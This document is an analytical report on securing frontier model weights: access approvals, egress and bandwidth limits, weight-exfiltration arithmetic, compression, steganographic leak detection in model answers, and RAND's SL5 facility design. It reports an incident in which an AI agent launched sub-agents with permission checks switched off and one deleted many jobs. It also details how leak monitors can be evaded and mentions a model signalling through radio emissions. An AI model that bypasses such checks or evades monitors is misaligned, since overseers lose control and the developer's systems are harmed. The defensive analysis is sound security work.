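According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists the same ten controls as six months earlier, with caveats on six of them redacted. Anthropic may have changed how it implements those controls in that time.

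Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes changes that aren't on the list. In early April, the security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Anthropic did this partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and partly because staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access no longer worked well. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

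Anthropic reports that it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some services shared between parts of the company. These measures limit what can load the weights as well as what can copy them, because a hacked program should no longer be able to pose as the one that loads them.

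The reduction in standing access also shows a limit of two-party approval. Anthropic had listed the approval rule in February, yet in April it still had enough accounts with standing access to make reducing their number a priority. These facts are compatible because access to a system that contains weights isn't necessarily permission to open the weight files. For example, an administrator of a serving node may never make a request that triggers the approval rule, but could be able to read the weights from the machine's memory. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts had standing access or how many still do.

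### OpenAI's AccessManager and its promise to partner countries

OpenAI described a similar system in June 2024 for the research clusters where it develops models. An internal service called AccessManager sends each access request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. OpenAI did not publish how long these permissions last or whether a renewal needs the same approvals as the original request.

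AccessManager is also designed to give people only the access their work requires. When employees need a resource but don't know which role grants access to it, they often request a broad one. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 suggest narrower roles that cover the resource. The model can suggest the wrong role, so the employee decides whether to request it and, where the policy requires, several people approve the request. Narrow roles limit the damage from a hijacked account even when the approvers make a mistake.

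OpenAI applied the same principle to programs. Each research workload got only the permissions set for its role, and a key management service stored passwords and other secrets and released them only to authorised workloads and users. OpenAI also restricted who could start the automated pipelines that built and changed its infrastructure, because those pipelines could use secrets that an ordinary employee couldn't. Several people had to approve code before it was merged into the version that OpenAI deployed.

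This description covers all three powers better than most published ones, but it concerns the research environment rather than the serving system. OpenAI also does not say who can change AccessManager's policies. It wrote that these can be "stringent or flexible" depending on the resource, so someone who can edit them could loosen the policy for weights.

OpenAI has made a broader promise about the data centres it plans with other governments. In *OpenAI for Countries*, it writes that no individual or entity will gain access to its "information systems, intellectual property, and models" without OpenAI's direct approval. The statement doesn't mention weights, but "models" almost certainly includes them, because access to models can't mean ordinary use of ChatGPT, which doesn't require OpenAI's individual approval.

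The promise means that OpenAI decides who gets access, which is important when a foreign partner owns the building or employs the technicians. It doesn't specify how OpenAI decides, so one manager's approval would satisfy it, whereas AccessManager required approval from several people. The promise also covers only authorised access, so it wouldn't stop someone from stealing weights from a partner's data centre.

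In the same statement, OpenAI accepts that the risks of some advanced models could be "incompatible with certain deployment environments" and says it will assess the risk before each new deployment. This may be a stronger protection, because nobody at a site can copy the weights of a model that OpenAI decides not to send there.

### Google DeepMind's move from access tiers to RAND's levels

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2024, set out five levels of security, most of them defined by who could reach a model's raw weights and how. It matched the top four approximately to levels in RAND's 2023 interim report.

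| Google's 2024 level | Who can reach the weights | Approximate RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Standard industry controls, such as multi-factor login | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the most valuable models, with development models kept apart from production ones | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach weights alone, except for a business need | 3 to 4 |
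| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | Weights generally inaccessible to people, even when several act together | 5 |

Levels 2 and 3 let some developers access weights on their own. Level 3 made this safer by controlling their workstations, which helps more against a hijacked account than against a developer who wants to steal the model. Only level 4 generally removed people's access. It was also the only level with measures specifically for serving, such as dedicated groups of machines and TPUs that support confidential computing.

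These descriptions did not show what Google had built. Google DeepMind called the levels mitigations that "may be applied" and had not yet decided which dangerous capabilities would require which level.

Critics at the time pointed out that the framework dealt mostly with developers' access. A Google DeepMind employee replied that the framework omitted many of RAND's measures because Google already used them, and gave an insider-threat programme and advanced red-teaming as examples, but didn't know the details of either. This informal reply is weak evidence that the measures work, but it is a good reason not to assume that a company lacks a control because its framework omits it.

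By version 3.1, Google DeepMind had replaced its own tiers with levels based on RAND's. This made its recommendations easier to compare with other companies' and put the emphasis on the attacker that a system should stop. But the 2024 tiers specified whether one person could still reach the weights alone at a given level, and the newer levels don't. Version 3.1 lists measures against such access as examples at level 3, without specifying who would be exempt. The 2024 version stated explicitly that the core research team would be exempt.

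### How much exposure an approval system removes

A simple calculation shows why developers replace standing access with temporary permissions. The numbers here are hypothetical and do not describe any real company.

Suppose that 100 employees have standing access to a model's weights. Because their accounts can reach the weights at any time, exposure is 100 × 24 = 2,400 account-hours a day. If the developer then introduces an approval system and staff need only ten two-hour sessions a day, exposure falls to 10 × 2 = 20 account-hours, a reduction of more than 99 per cent.

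If the sessions are spread evenly among the 100 employees, a thief who hijacks one account at a random moment has a 1 in 120 chance of getting live access to the weights, compared with certain access under the old system.

Temporary permissions work best against attackers who have access only briefly. Each employee has a session about once every ten days, so malware that stays hidden on one laptop for a few weeks will probably be there when its owner next gets approval. Temporary permissions therefore need to be combined with monitoring that keeps attackers from staying that long.

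#### Programs with standing access

The calculation also leaves out the programs that load weights. If each of the 68 servers in the earlier estimate has one account that can load the model at any time, those accounts add 68 × 24 = 1,632 account-hours a day.

| Accounts | Before approvals, account-hours a day | After approvals, account-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 employees | 2,400 | 20 |
| 68 loading programs | 1,632 | 1,632 |
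| Total | 4,032 | 1,652 |

The reduction is now only 59 per cent, and programs account for nearly all the remaining exposure. An hour of access by a program should be less dangerous than an hour of access by an engineer if the program can only load weights, and only on a machine that has passed attestation. If the program's password works from any machine, a thief would do better to steal the password than to try to get through the approval system.

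AI agents can act with an employee's permissions, which makes it harder to separate access by people from access by programs. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so staff learned about the agents only from the deletion. There is no indication that the agents touched any weights. But a count of active accounts would have shown one employee while several programs were acting with few restrictions. Anthropic has since added controls that it believes would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

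#### Approvers who don't look closely

Two people who agree to steal the weights can defeat two-party approval, but a careless approver is probably a more common problem. Nearly every request will be legitimate, so someone who approves requests without reading them will almost always be right.

Claude's coding tool usually asks the user before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because so few commands are malicious that users stop being careful. People who approve requests for model weights may take more care, because those requests are rarer and more serious. A developer could test this by occasionally submitting requests with poor reasons and counting how many the approvers refuse.

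#### Administrators who can grant access

A count of the people who can read the weights leaves out administrators who can't read them but could grant that permission to any account in a minute. An assessor should also ask how many people can change the access rules and whether each change needs a second person's approval. OpenAI keeps the configuration of its research infrastructure as code, and automated checks enforce the expected settings on every change, usually several times a day. If the access rules are part of that code, the system may reverse an administrator's direct edit to a permission within a few hours, but that could be long enough to copy the weights.

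## Limiting what can leave the serving network

An attacker who gets past the access rules and reaches readable weights still has to move them off the network. Developers can restrict which addresses a machine may contact (a destination rule) and how much data may leave in a given time (a bandwidth limit). Security writers often call both "egress controls", but they stop different kinds of theft.

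Suppose an intruder has taken over a node that holds a model's weights and tries to upload them to a rented server. If the node is allowed to contact only the API server, the upload fails, however slowly the intruder sends the data. But the node has to send its answers to the API server, which passes them on to customers, and the intruder may be one of those customers. Restricting destinations can't block this route without shutting down the service, though limiting bandwidth can at least slow the theft.

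| Attempted theft | Effect of a destination rule | Effect of a bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast upload to the thief's own server | Blocks it | Slows it and makes it easier to notice |
| The same upload, spread over months | Blocks it | May miss it |
| Copy to an approved cloud storage service, in the thief's account | Blocks it only if the rule distinguishes between accounts | Slows it |
| Weights hidden in answers to the thief's own requests | None | Slows it |
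| Removal of a disk or server from the building | None | None |

Both kinds of control have to operate outside the machine they restrict, for example in the network equipment it connects to, because an intruder who controls the machine can switch off any limit it applies to itself. Google's Private AI Compute restricts destinations with lists of permitted services, but these lack this protection because a malicious program could ignore them.

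### Which addresses a machine may contact

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers must list every permitted destination, so any route they overlook stays closed. A serving cluster needs at least one exception to send out its answers, but Anthropic didn't publish the exceptions or specify whether "our computing clusters" includes every machine that serves Claude.

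Cloud storage is likely a second exception. This is a problem because a thief can open an account with the same cloud provider and copy the weights there. One control on Anthropic's February 2026 list addresses this with cloud platform policies that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

OpenAI's measures from August 2026 apply to the environments where it trains and evaluates models, so they don't show how it isolates the servers behind ChatGPT. OpenAI added controls to isolate higher-risk and untrusted workloads from the internet. It designed them so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough for an attacker to reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI gave no bandwidth figure. An assessor could reasonably ask whether a company's serving machines have the same protection. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier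 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published eleven days earlier, lists "restricted network and tool access" among the stricter controls for its more capable models, but the company was still implementing those controls.

Both companies published these accounts after incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached outside systems without authorisation.

The network policies on OpenAI's research clusters in 2024 also restricted where traffic could go. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a rate limit on internal interfaces. This resembles a bandwidth limit, but an intruder who reads the weights from a node's memory bypasses those interfaces. Google DeepMind's examples for level 3 include measures to stop data from leaving.

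RAND's 2024 benchmarks also restrict what can leave the network. At SL3, the interface returns only tokens or their scores, and by SL5 the network is isolated. RAND accepted that a commercial service has to be online, which limits how far it can be isolated, so some outgoing traffic remains even in a strict design.

### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

The case for limiting bandwidth rests on the size of the weights. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Stealing a large model means sending terabytes, whereas stealing one customer's records may take only a few megabytes, which can pass unnoticed in a day's ordinary traffic. With limited bandwidth, a thief sending terabytes must either take a long time or use so much of the connection that the transfer stands out.

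Anthropic called its bandwidth controls more "unique" and "experimental" than its other measures, many of which copy established practice. It wrote that the controls can also reveal a possible theft through unusual bandwidth use, and that its security systems can then block the suspicious traffic.

The limits were "preliminary" in May 2025. The February 2026 report listed them first among its ten controls and dropped that word, which may mean that the limits had matured, though this is thin evidence. According to ai.rud.is, they were still on the list in August. Anthropic gave no figure for the permitted rate in May 2025 or in the February list.

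Anthropic also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. This is plausible, because engineers can't choose a low limit until they know which outgoing traffic is legitimate. That traffic probably includes logs and backups. It may also include the weights, since Claude runs on three other companies' clouds and each new model has to be sent there. A thief would look for such an exception to the limit, so a developer should preferably open it for one transfer at a time.

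In its research on the trusted loader, Anthropic suggested another bandwidth limit on the servers that hold readable weights. If the loader enforced it, the limit would still work after an intruder had taken over the rest of the serving software. An intruder who broke into the loader could remove the limit, so the one on the network outside would still be necessary. Anthropic said it might need the additional limit as models improve, but did not commit to building it.

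### How long a theft takes

The time needed to send a model out of a network is its size divided by the rate of transfer:

time = size / rate

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If a node writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, it sends out 40 kilobytes a second.

| Route out | Rate | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
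| Unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second | 1.25 GB/s | 27 minutes |
| One node, limited to its normal text output | 40 kB/s | 579 days |
| 1,000 nodes, each limited to its normal text output | 40 MB/s | 14 hours |

The first two rows show why the idea is attractive. A node needs only a tiny fraction of its bandwidth to answer users, and limiting it to that fraction increases the time needed to steal the model from half an hour to 19 months. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

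Slowing the theft helps only if somebody reacts in time. OpenAI's monitoring of its models in research gives an idea of how fast a well-staffed team might respond. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An intruder with an unrestricted connection could copy the whole model within the first 30 minutes.

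### Adding up the traffic of every node

Per-node limits protect the weights much less than the second row of the table suggests if an intruder controls many nodes. In the third row, the intruder controls 1,000 nodes, each of which can send a different thousandth of the weights while staying within its own limit, and the theft takes 14 hours. This is plausible because the nodes run the same software, so one malicious update could reach all of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger with 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of a model, possibly before anyone can intervene.

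A developer therefore has to count outgoing data across the whole fleet as well as at each node. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. It credits RAND's 2024 report, among others, with the idea of capping the total.

However, a cap on the total could miss a slow theft. The 1,000 nodes in the example send out about 3.5 terabytes of genuine answers every day, which is more than the size of the model. A thief who replaced all the answers with weights would be noticed at once, because every customer would receive nonsense. But adding the weights to the normal traffic over 30 days would raise the total by less than 2 per cent, and most services probably vary by more than that from one week to the next.

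The developer can use the number of tokens the API server delivered to estimate how many bytes should have left the network, then compare the count with that estimate and investigate any excess. Counting by account also helps, because a thief who takes the weights out through ordinary answers would have to receive them through either a few accounts with enormous traffic or a great many accounts.

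### What compression does to the figures

A thief can compress the weights before sending them out of the network. Developers already compress models to make them run faster, but their methods have to produce weights that an accelerator can use immediately. A thief can accept a slow and expensive recovery. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further this allows the weights to be compressed.

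Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then restored it and trained it further on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of its original training data. The restored model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 1.6 per cent lower than the original's. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same extra training, so the recovered ability must have come from the compressed weights. They call this 16-fold compression. Going from two bytes per parameter to 1.15 bits is nearer 14-fold, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

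Larger models may compress further. Brown and colleagues suggest their method could shrink Llama-3-70B 160-fold. For that model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the restored model still works. The next table applies both ratios to the hypothetical 2-terabyte model.

| Rate | Uncompressed | 16-fold (125 GB) | 160-fold (12.5 GB) |
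|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One node, 40 kB/s | 579 days | 36 days | 3.6 days |
| 1,000 nodes, 40 MB/s | 14 hours | 52 minutes | 5 minutes |

These ratios assume that the developer stores two bytes per parameter. If the developer already serves the model at one byte per parameter, the thief starts with a file half the size, and each compression ratio is halved.

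Brown and colleagues combine the main factors in a formula, which amounts to:

days needed = *M* / (*c* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model, *c* is how many times smaller compression makes it, *E* is the output one account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls and *s* is the share of the output in which the thief can hide data. Developers can't do much about *c*, although the paper tests ways of making weights harder to compress. They have more influence over the others. Usage limits reduce *E*, checks on new customers reduce *N* and inspection of the answers reduces *s*.

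The formula also shows that compression lowers the thief's chance of being caught. Suppose the developer has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft on any given day. A thief who needs 579 days has a 0.3 per cent chance of finishing undetected, and one who needs 36 days has a 70 per cent chance.

#### Setting a limit that still lets the answers out

Compressing stolen weights can push the safe limit on outgoing traffic below what the service needs. Suppose the developer takes an hour to notice a theft and cut the connection, and wants to lose no more than a tenth of the weights in that time. If the weights are uncompressed, a cap of 56 megabytes a second across the fleet is enough, and it leaves room for the 40 megabytes a second of genuine answers. If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the cap has to fall to 3.5 megabytes a second, which is too low for those answers.

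*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that ordinary language compresses extremely well, while weights are generally harder to compress. Defenders could therefore also use compression, by compressing the answers before they cross the boundary and setting the cap to match the smaller volume. In this example, the answers would have to shrink nearly twelvefold to fit under the cap.

The paper also proposes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. A weaker "gateway" model would write the full answer for the user, and would send the strong model only questions that can be answered in very few bits. The strong model's data centre would then send out far less data than if the strong model wrote the answer itself. This is a research proposal, and a developer would have to test whether customers got answers nearly as good as the strong model's own.

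Speech, images and video make a low cap harder to achieve. Brown and colleagues assume that an average text user receives ten pages a day, which is about 27 kilobytes at four bytes per token. They also consider a user who receives half an hour of speech. Even at a modest 32 kilobits per second, that is 7.2 megabytes, or about 270 times as much. A developer that serves text and speech from separate clusters could at least keep the low cap on the text cluster.

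### Checking answers for hidden data

Under a bandwidth limit, every byte of an answer counts as a byte that could be stolen. The developer can do better by checking that the answers are what the model would have written, because an attacker could use steganography to hide data inside text that looks ordinary. Simple filters can catch an answer made of raw numbers, and slightly better ones look for text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Rinberg and colleagues consider both kinds of filter worth having and say they take few resources, but think a capable attacker could easily evade them.

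Their own method relies on how a model chooses words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the server picks one using random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, a second server should pick nearly the same tokens. Hiding data in the output changes some of these choices, so the developer can look for it in four steps.

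1. The API server records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records.
3. It processes each sampled prompt and answer again and works out which tokens the seed should have produced.
4. The security team investigates answers that differ by more than honest errors can explain.

Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verification server already has the whole answer and can examine all of it in parallel. This is typically three to ten times as fast as generating text. The check also detects ordinary bugs, because a faulty server produces the wrong tokens too.

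Honest servers don't match perfectly. Computers round numbers, and a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change the chosen token. The check has to tolerate these differences, and the tolerance leaves an attacker some room. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the share of the output that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent, which slows a thief at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They write "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the one-day figure works only with gigabytes.)

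In the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 nodes, a 200-fold slowdown would increase the time needed to steal the 2-terabyte model from 14 hours to 116 days. If the attacker compressed the model 16-fold, the theft would take about a week. The check is a large improvement over a bandwidth limit alone, but the developer would still need to notice the theft within days.

The result depends on the attacker being unable to reach the log or the verification server, predict which answers the developer will check, or send data out by another route, such as the timing of the replies. The security of the API server is therefore especially important, because it keeps the log and is exposed to the internet. A developer that ran the API server on the same machine as the model would lose the benefit of the check.

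#### How often an honest server sets off the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as 1 in 100 in the summary but 1 in 10,000 in the list of results. If the rate applies to each token and the developer checks all output, a node generating 10,000 tokens a second would produce 100 false flags a second at the first rate and one at the second. Even one a second is too many for people to investigate individually.

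Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to solve this problem by gathering evidence over many answers. They found that honest servers produced at least one mismatched token in 41 to 87 per cent of answers, depending on the model, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of exfiltration. A mismatch is more suspicious when the correct token scored well above the alternatives, because rounding rarely changes which token is chosen in that case.

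Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*))

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ*, which is chosen based on earlier answers, sets how strongly the monitor reacts. For example, if *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. Four suspicious answers in a row would then raise the score from 1 to over 900, above the alarm threshold of 200.

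An honest server's score doesn't tend to grow, because on average the clean answers cancel out the suspicious ones. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 0.5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in estimating *q* raises the bound to 1 per cent. In practice the monitor keeps seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and uses their average.

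The results on four open models depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the seed. The last column of this table covers an attacker who knew it, at the highest rate of hidden data the researchers tested for that attacker, over 250 answers.

| Model | Seed unknown: median answers before the alarm | Seed known: hidden bits per token | Seed known: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
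| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor detected every simulated attack by someone without the seed and raised no false alarms on legitimate traffic. It detected few or none of the slowest leaks when the attacker had the seed. An intruder who fully controls a node that chooses the tokens could probably obtain the seed, so a developer should base its plans on the weaker results.

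The two models on which the monitor did worst are both mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Honest servers running these models also produced more mismatches, which made an attack easier to hide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, and recommend measuring the errors of each serving system separately. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those used to set up the monitor, so a public service that often updates its software would have to repeat the measurements often.

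They also tested the 2025 method, setting it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It missed every attack by someone without the seed, and it raised at least one false alarm in nearly every run of 250 honest answers. The test was harsh because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how a developer should combine individual flags into an alarm. But it shows that the method needs a good rule for combining them before anyone could rely on it.

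Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so the company is evidently interested in the approach. But the experiments used open models, and the papers are not evidence that Anthropic checks Claude's answers this way.

#### Secrets small enough to slip through

With knowledge of the seed, an attacker hid at most 0.03 bits per token in Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers, which is very little for someone stealing a model. If all 1,000 hypothetical nodes leaked at that rate and the thief received every answer, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take about 20 months, or 38 days with 16-fold compression.

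A typical encryption key has 256 bits, which would fit into about 8,400 tokens, less than a second of one node's output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing bulk theft does not protect small secrets. A thief who already had a copy of the encrypted weights would need only the key, and no practical bandwidth limit on the serving nodes would keep the key from leaving. The developer therefore has to limit outgoing data from the storage that holds the encrypted files as strictly as from the nodes that run the model.

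## Inference facilities designed to resist the most capable states

A commercial serving network has to stay connected to the public, run software that changes often and admit repair staff. A leading state has the money and patience to exploit all three. RAND's August 2026 design removes most of these weaknesses by giving up much of a commercial service's convenience.

### RAND's secure inference data center

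RAND calls the facility a secure inference data center (SIDC). It would operate at SL5 and run models that a developer had trained elsewhere. The design is meant to keep weights, algorithms and users' data secret and to stop anyone from altering them. A state that couldn't steal a model might still tamper with it, for example by making it give bad advice whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

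The design has four main elements:

- The facility is divided into strictly separate parts, or realms, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically reach the others.
- Data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction, restrict what can pass between parts of the system.
- Engineers formally verify the protocols for communication between realms, meaning that they prove mathematically that the protocols follow stated rules.
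- Each part is purpose-built and has as few features as possible.

Suppose the rules for the outgoing link allow only text, at most 2,000 characters per reply, and only in answer to an open request. A proof that the program enforces these rules covers every possible input, including those that testers didn't think to try. But it doesn't show that the rules are strict enough, since 2,000 permitted characters can still hide a piece of the weights. Proofs also become much harder as programs grow, which is a good reason to keep the parts small.

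RAND describes its method as "concept-to-circuit". *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer and Young (March 2026), shows what such a method can involve. Comer works at RAND, and the data centre in the slides is so similar to the SIDC that it may be an early version of it, though the slides don't use that name. Comer and Young began with the losses that the data centre had to prevent and the steps it had to perform. They then removed unnecessary steps and features, defined what each remaining controller must do, and repeated the process. The resulting design had fixed software, no networking, custom parts, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside".

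### How a one-way link works

A data diode typically consists of an optical fibre with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so an intruder who controls every computer there still can't send anything back along the fibre. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it relies on software rules, which an intruder may be able to change.

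The drawback of a diode is that the sender never learns whether the data arrived. On most internet connections, the receiver confirms each piece and requests any that are missing. A diode blocks those replies, so the sender has to include enough spare copies in advance. Suppose someone sends a 2-terabyte model as 2 million one-megabyte blocks, and the link loses one block in 1,000 at random. Sending each block once would lose about 2,000 blocks. Sending each twice would lose about two, and sending each three times would probably lose none. Real systems use error-correcting codes, which achieve the same reliability with less repetition.

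The diode's direction determines what it protects. A diode that only lets data in prevents anyone from stealing weights through the link, but it also prevents users from getting answers. One that only lets data out allows an operator to publish readings from a power station without letting attackers send commands to the station.

A question-and-answer service needs traffic in both directions. Two data diodes pointing opposite ways provide it, but an attacker could still send a malicious prompt through one and receive weights through the other. The design helps because all replies leave through a single device that does nothing else, where the operator can check and limit them.

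### A prompt, a reply and a new model

RAND's summary lists the elements of the design but doesn't explain how a request moves through them. A generic facility with two diodes could work as follows.

1. A user at an approved terminal types a question. A server in the intake realm rejects anything except text of a permitted length, then gives the question a number.
2. The inward diode carries the question to the inference realm, where a receiver checks that it arrived intact.
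3. The weight-holding nodes run the model and pass the answer to an output realm, which has no weights of its own.
4. A small program in the output realm checks the answer's format and holds it until the limit on outgoing data allows it to leave.
5. The outward diode carries the answer to a delivery server, which uses the number to return it to the right user.

If the inward diode loses a question, the receiver can't request it again, so the user's terminal has to wait for a set time and then resend it.

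A new model could enter through the inward diode or on a disk. The inward link could be as fast as the operator likes, because it couldn't carry anything out. Staff would check the developer's digital signature to confirm that nobody had altered the model on the way. A disk that entered the facility could never leave, because someone might have copied weights onto it.

The new model would also have to run on the software already installed. If the model had a different architecture, engineers might have to change that software and redo some of the proofs.

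### Limiting the way out

An intruder in the inference realm can hide weights in ordinary-looking text that passes a check on the format of replies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for facilities at this level, therefore relies on hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap limits a theft even if nobody detects it. It works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the standard calls for other controls where they aren't.

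They don't specify the size of the cap, but a rough calculation shows how tight it might be. For the theft of a 2-terabyte model to take at least two years, by which time the model would probably be out of date, the cap could be no higher than about 32 kilobytes, or 7,900 tokens, a second. If the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, the cap would have to fall to about 2 kilobytes, or 500 tokens, a second.

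At 500 tokens a second, the whole facility could send one medium-length reply per second, or about 86,000 a day. That could be plenty for a government agency. The hypothetical commercial fleet of 1,000 nodes would generate 20,000 times as much text.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a facility with a small allowance of outgoing bandwidth could remove the model's reasoning from its replies, combine results before sending them, or send only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out. Each option saves bandwidth, but people outside see less of the reasoning behind an answer, which makes the model's behaviour harder to check.

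### What the design gives up

RAND accepts three operating constraints that limit where the design is useful: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

Limited connectivity makes it hard for a model to do tasks that involve frequent contact with outside systems. A model that searches the web, for example, may send dozens of requests before it answers. Each search would have to leave through one diode and its results return through the other, and an intruder could hide data in the searches.

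Freezing the software gives an attacker fewer chances to insert malicious code through an update, but it also prevents the operator from quickly repairing a flaw or installing a faster version of the serving program. If the operator discovered a serious flaw, it would have to either keep running the flawed software or reopen an update process designed to stay closed.

With restricted physical access, technicians can't come and go to replace broken parts. One solution is to install spare servers at the start and leave the broken ones in place. If 5 per cent of servers fail each year, a facility that needs 100 working servers after three years has to start with about 117.

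RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security is the most natural fit because its users are few, already vetted and used to working in secure buildings. Emergency response is a less obvious fit. Comer and Young chose a "delay-tolerant, intermittent" service, which would not suit an emergency team that needs an answer within minutes. If the SIDC has the same limitation, it would be more useful for disaster planning than for disaster response.

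### What the SL5 Standard requires

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 to make SL5 possible for AI developers by 2028 or 2029. The group wants a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The standard's first version, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

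Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. They add that being thanked doesn't necessarily mean endorsement. The acknowledgments are evidence that the companies' security teams know about the requirements, but not that any company has promised to meet them.

#### Networks

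The standard describes a network with no connection to outside networks and no publicly accessible parts. The network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the systems that use the weights directly. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively. Researchers and their AI models can experiment more freely in the rest of the network, which doesn't hold the weights.

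Each enclave must be in a single building and have no direct network link to another enclave. Anything too large for the outgoing cap, such as a full set of weights, must travel on encrypted physical media. Encrypted links may join other parts of the network in different cities, but they must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether even this is enough against a leading state.

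They also treat incoming data as a danger. Prompts, documents and code from outside must stay in a separate staging area until automated screening clears them, and people review what the screening flags. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect inputs that a sophisticated attacker has designed to manipulate a model.

#### Accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to protect itself even if an intruder controls the server around it. It must:

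- have its own hardware identity and prove to others what it is running;
- block the server from reading its memory, under rules that only the accelerator can change;
- encrypt data sent to other accelerators;
- run only signed code;
- resist or detect physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted.

Commercial chips don't yet meet every requirement on this list. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues exploited the same kind of dependence to fool NVIDIA's attestation. Chipmakers' threat models also exclude physical attacks. A developer that wants better chips has to approach manufacturers during the design stage, which is one reason the target is 2028 or 2029.

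Another weakness of signed code is that an intruder might run several approved operations in an order that copies out the weights, although none of them could do so alone. Two possible defences are to have the chip's firmware accept only approved sequences, and to combine many small operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either would work for normal inference and training.

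#### Buildings and staff

The building requirements adapt US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They generally forbid windows and wireless devices. Visitors pass through interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must always be present.

The standard covers radio shielding in more depth than any developer's published description does. It requires 100 decibels of shielding for the racks that hold the most sensitive models, enough to cut the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Spies can learn secrets from the faint radio emissions of electronic equipment, and Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary those emissions to send messages.

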